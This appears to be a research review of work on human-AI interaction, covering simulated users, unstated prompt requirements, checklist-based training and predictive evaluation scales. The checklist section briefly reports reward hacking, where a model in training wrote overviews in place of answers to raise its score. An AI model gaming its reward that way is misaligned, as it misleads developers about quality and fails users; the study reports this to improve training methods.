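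All four models are now old, and a stronger one might need less help. Shen and colleagues accept that full automation suits some tasks. For the rest, they argue that even a perfect planner can't know what users haven't told it or haven't yet decided. AI Chains had already let people correct a model's work halfway through, and here the user's goal can change along the way too. *Kolab* (2026), other researchers' benchmark of how professionals work with AI agents, similarly criticizes tests of agents working alone.

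### Can simulated users stand in for people?

Wu's Okawa project is about this problem of undecided users. According to Kohlhaas, Wu will look for ways that agents can help people discover their preferences and understand trade-offs, for example when they compare products. She will also study teams whose members have competing priorities. Wu plans to release an open-source framework that uses simulated users to test how well agents uncover preferences, present alternatives and respond to feedback.

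Simulated users are attractive because studies with people are expensive, slow and hard to reproduce, as Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) point out in *SimulatorArena*. But a language model playing a user may not behave like a real one. Wu and 14 co-authors proposed a CHI panel on when HCI researchers can use simulated data, in *Human Subjects Research in the Age of Generative AI* (Hwang, Bernstein and colleagues, 2025). The proposal did not test whether simulated users behave like real ones.

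The customer service study tested how closely simulated users match people. Zhou and colleagues gave people and 31 simulated users the same 165 tasks with the same agent. They scored each simulator from 0 to 100 on how closely its behavior, its ratings of the agent and the agent's success rate matched those seen with people. The best simulator scored 76.0, while groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7.

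The simulators were too easy to deal with. Only 1% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29% of people's, and 49% were polite, compared with 15%. Simulators also tended to give more details up front and to complain less when something went wrong. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people but up to 77.8% with simulators. GPT-4o scored 71.2 on the 100-point scale. It also played the traveler in the planning experiment, so that experiment's results may be too optimistic as well.

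Better prompts may not be enough to fix this. When the team told a simulator based on GPT-5-mini to act more like the people in the study, some habits improved but its overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6. Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons and then having people repeat a smaller set of tasks, to check that the agents rank in the same order.

That check matters even more for the Okawa project. The customers in the study, human and simulated, had written instructions telling them what they wanted. If a simulated user's preferences are in its prompt, an agent can uncover them by asking the right questions. But an undecided person may have no answer until they have seen some options, and may then change their mind.

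## How does the Carnegie Mellon group get models to do what users want, and test whether they do?

Even people who know what they want rarely put all of it in a prompt. Someone building a travel assistant might describe the task, ask for a friendly tone and tell the model to clarify ambiguous requests, but forget to have it mention visas or bad weather. The model then has to guess. A person chatting with a model can ask again if the guess is wrong, but a developer's prompt has to work for every customer.

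### What prompts leave out

In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) measured how well models guess requirements that a prompt leaves out. They drew up 20 requirements for each of three tasks (explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions). They used GPT-4o to generate candidates from existing prompts, possible failures and the mistakes of smaller models, and kept those that at least one of three people thought important. Each test prompt stated ten of the 20 requirements, and a script or a language model checked the outputs against all 20.

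On average, the three models tested (GPT-4o, o3-mini and Llama 3.3 70B) met a requirement 22.6% less often when the prompt left it out. But in 41.1% of cases, they met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. In the other 59% of cases, they fell below this strict threshold but may still have met the requirement often.

The models reached this threshold in 70.7% of cases for format requirements, but in only 22.9% for requirements that apply in certain situations, such as weather warnings. Developers seem to have trouble telling which requirements they need to write down. The models could guess 65.2% of the requirements from existing prompts without being told them.

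A model may guess an unstated requirement correctly, but its next version may not. After an update within the same model family, performance dropped by more than 20% on 5.9% of unstated requirements, almost twice the rate for stated ones. For example, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o was 48% less likely than the May version to produce text that was easy to skim. A developer who had never written this requirement down would have had little reason to check it again.

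The models followed requirements less reliably when a prompt listed many of them, so stating everything is not a complete solution. They met a requirement 98.7% of the time when it was the only one in the prompt. With 19 requirements, this fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama. Some requirements conflicted with each other, but others seemed to go unmet because the list was long.

Yang and colleagues propose using software to decide what goes in a prompt, and they built two prompt optimizers, programs that try out versions of a prompt and keep the best one. The first rewords the prompt. The second chooses which requirements to include. Twenty requirements allow about a million combinations, so the program uses the results of early trials to choose which combinations to try next. Both programs judge a prompt by how well the outputs meet the requirements, so they can leave out any requirement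 the model meets without being told.

Starting from prompts with 19 requirements, the rewording program raised Llama's accuracy by 5.8 points on average. The switching program raised it by 3.8 points and made the prompts more than 40% shorter. The gains were uneven, and travel advice, the paper's main example, improved by less than one point with either program.

The study used artificial prompts and involved no users, so it doesn't show how much harm missing requirements do in real products. Current models also follow long prompts better than the ones tested, so the paper's accuracy figures are probably out of date. Its advice to keep testing unstated requirements probably still applies, because any update can change what a model does by default.

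### Teaching people to write requirements

The optimizers need an initial list of requirements, which someone has to choose. In *What Should We Engineer in Prompts?* (2024), Ma, Peng and colleagues tested whether people can learn to write such lists.

Their 30 participants had little or no background in NLP. In tests before and after training, they tried to reproduce existing programs, such as a tic-tac-toe game or a travel chatbot. They played the game or read sample conversations to work out what the program did, then wrote a prompt for it. The score was the average of the percentage of the program's requirements that the prompt stated correctly and the percentage of the program's features that appeared when GPT-4o followed the prompt.

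All participants had 40 minutes of training with the same two programs, a Tetris game and an email proofreader. Half watched a 20-minute YouTube tutorial on prompting and then practiced with ChatGPT. The other half used a tutor the team built on GPT-4o and wrote only requirements, not whole prompts.

If a learner mixed up the rows and columns of the Tetris board, the tutor's feedback was to check the dimensions. When they got a requirement right, it showed them an expert's wording. It could also build the game with the learner's mistake in it. For example, if they wrote only "Use keys to move pieces", the pieces might also move upward, because the instruction didn't rule that out.

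The group with the tutor improved from 21.9% to 40.9%. The group with the tutorial started at 24.8% and gained 0.7 points. Most of the improvement came from leaving out fewer requirements (3.2 per person, down from 5.6). Participants made slightly more mistakes in the requirements they wrote (0.7, up from 0.5).

Running everyone's prompts through a popular prompt optimizer afterwards did not close the gap between the groups. Good requirements also still mattered with a stronger model. When Ma and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with o3-mini, output quality correlated more strongly with the quality of the requirements (0.80, up from 0.71).

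This is a large gain for 40 minutes of practice, but the test favored the group with the tutor, since the tutor had also asked them to work out the requirements of a finished program. Someone with a new idea has no finished program to copy, and the tutor would have no list of correct requirements to check theirs against. The second test also came right after the training, so it can't show whether the skill lasts. The group with the tutor spent longer on their prompts (19 minutes against 14), so some of the gain may come from extra effort.

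### Training models with instruction checklists

A developer can also train the model to follow requests more closely. The usual way is to train a second model, called a reward model, to score answers, and then train the main model to give answers that score highly. However, it is often unclear what a high score represents, and the main model may learn to raise its score without giving better answers, which researchers call reward hacking.

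Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, replaced the reward model with a separate instruction checklist for each request. Their method has six steps:

1. Take an instruction. The team used 130,000 of them from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.
2. Write the checklist. Four small models answer the instruction, some better than others. A larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, reads their answers and lists the ways an answer could fail, as yes-or-no questions with weights from 0 to 100.
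3. Have the model in training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, write two answers.
4. Score both answers on every question. The larger model gives a score from 0 to 100, and does so 25 times to get a stable average. If code can settle the question, such as whether a certain word appears, the team averages the code's verdict (0 or 100) with the model's score.
5. Combine the scores into a weighted average for each answer. Keep the 40% of pairs that differ most on at least one question, and mark the better and worse answer in each.
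6. Train the model to prefer the better answers, using a standard technique called direct preference optimization.

Suppose a checklist has two questions, with weights of 100 and 50. An answer that scores 90 on the first and 30 on the second gets (100 × 90 + 50 × 30) / 150 = 70. An answer that scores 60 on both gets 60, so the first answer is better.

The flawed answers in the second step mattered. When the larger model wrote checklists from the instruction alone, training helped less on FollowBench and slightly lowered the IFEval score, two of the benchmarks in the table below.

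Checklists are also open to reward hacking. In early experiments, the model sometimes wrote an overview of an answer instead of the answer. The team then added a requirement to every checklist that the response address the request directly and have a suitable tone.

The table compares the results with those from two leading reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM:

| Benchmark | Before training | Skywork | ArmoRM | Checklists |
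|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 77.3 | 76.0 | 76.0 | 78.6 |
| InFoBench | 78.1 | 82.0 | 83.5 | 84.1 |
| FollowBench | 71.4 | 69.5 | 70.4 | 75.3 |
| Arena-Hard | 51.3 | 55.1 | 50.8 | 54.6 |
| AlpacaEval | 33.5 | 44.8 | 37.6 | 36.2 |

(The first three benchmarks test whether answers meet specific constraints, and the FollowBench row shows how often an answer met all of them. The last two use more general requests and show how often the model's answer beat one from GPT-4.)

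The paper's title slightly overstates the results. Checklists were the only method that improved all five scores, but Skywork did slightly better on Arena-Hard and much better on AlpacaEval. The three benchmarks where checklists came first score answers against lists of constraints, similar to those the model trained on.

The reward models were better than checklists, however, at picking the preferable of two answers on the RewardBench benchmark. On its safety questions, checklists scored 71.4 and Skywork 93.0. Viswanathan and colleagues note that other researchers have also found that this kind of accuracy poorly predicts how well a reward model trains another model. They also say their method is "not designed as a substitute for safety alignment", so a developer would still need separate safety training.

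The method needs a lot of computing time, mostly to score the answers, which took about four days on eight H100s, which are high-end AI chips. Training took about three hours. Asking for five scores instead of 25 cuts the scoring time by more than half but makes the gains on FollowBench less consistent. The method also relied on a teacher model about ten times the size of the model being trained, so the results don't show whether it would improve a model that is already among the strongest.

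### Predicting where a model will fail

A checklist can show whether one answer meets one request. Someone choosing a model also wants to know how it will handle requests that nobody has tested. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026), in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, published in *Nature*, try to predict this from the abilities a task requires. Wu is one of its many authors, and the University of Cambridge led the work, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026). (Lexin Zhou, the first author, is not the Zhou who led the customer service study.)

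The method rates test questions and models on the same 18 scales. Eleven cover general abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover areas of knowledge, and the other two measure how unusual a question is and how much work it takes. GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on each scale, from 0 for no demand to 5 or more. Its ratings agreed well with those of five human raters.

To measure a model's ability on one scale, the team looks at questions that demand at least as much on that scale as on any other. The model's success rate usually falls as the demand rises, and its ability is roughly the demand level at which it gets half the questions right. The 18 abilities together make up the model's profile.

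A small version of DeepSeek-R1, for example, has abilities of 4.5 in quantitative reasoning and 4.3 in logical reasoning. A typical question from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, requires only 2 in quantitative reasoning and 1 in logical reasoning. The model got 90.5% of GSM8K right, but 13.3% of OlymMATH Hard, where the demands are around 4 or 5. Both benchmarks are supposed to test mathematical reasoning, so someone who saw only one score could easily misjudge what the model can do.

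Many benchmarks also test something other than what their makers intended. MedCalcBench is meant to test medical calculation, but its results depend largely on whether a model can find the right details in a long text. None of the 20 benchmarks covered a good range of difficulty in the abilities it claimed to test without also relying heavily on other abilities.

To predict success on individual questions, Zhou and colleagues trained a simple statistical model on the demand ratings and each AI model's past results. They measured its accuracy by how often it gives a higher chance of success to a question the AI gets right than to one it gets wrong. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The averages across 15 AI models were:

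- 0.84 on new questions from familiar tasks
- 0.81 on tasks left out of the training data
- 0.75 on benchmarks left out of the training data

A language model trained to make the same predictions from the text of the questions did about as well on familiar tasks. It scored 0.79 on new tasks, slightly behind the statistical model, and fell further behind on new benchmarks. The statistical model also needs far less computing time, about four seconds on a laptop chip once the ratings exist, compared with around 300 hours on a graphics processor for the language model.

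Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary for general readers, gives the method's accuracy on new tasks as about 88%. This figure probably comes from the 0.88 that the paper reports for GPT-4o, the best result among the 15 models. However, the 0.88 applies to familiar tasks and is not a percentage of correct predictions.

The scales cover only text and have few questions at the highest level, which limits what researchers can learn from them about current models. The team also left out tasks with several valid answers, because software can't grade them reliably. This excludes much of what Wu's group studies, such as planning a trip with someone who is still making up their mind.

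*SPHERE* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) offers a card for evaluations of systems like these. Its five questions cover what researchers evaluated, how, with whom, over what period, and how they checked the evaluation itself. Ma, Zhao and colleagues tried the card out on 39 published systems.

### Statements on alignment, safety and control

In AI research, alignment means getting systems to act in line with what people want or value. On her homepage, Wu describes her research without mentioning catastrophic risk or AI regulation. The Okawa announcement mentions human control, but only as a general aim of her work.

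Papers she co-wrote go further, but they present the views of whole teams. Ma and colleagues describe writing requirements as a way for people to "maintain agency and control of the goals" while software takes over the rest of prompt writing. Ma, Zhao and colleagues say that developers should monitor a system for failures after release and, in extreme cases, remove it. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a system could turn down requests when it predicts a harmful or costly failure. They also invite other researchers to add scales for values and tendencies that matter for safety.

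Wu and ten others proposed a 2025 CHI workshop on "bidirectional human-AI alignment", which Hua Shen led. *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2024) describes the two directions as aligning AI to humans and aligning humans to AI. *Human-AI Interaction Alignment* (2025), the call for the workshop's 2026 edition, describes a process in which humans and AI adapt to each other over time. dblp lists neither text among Wu's papers, so they aren't evidence of her own views.

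Her group's projects on checklists and on requirement training together cover both directions. Wu also co-wrote the proposals for three earlier CHI workshops (2022, 2023 and 2024) on trust and reliance when people work with AI.
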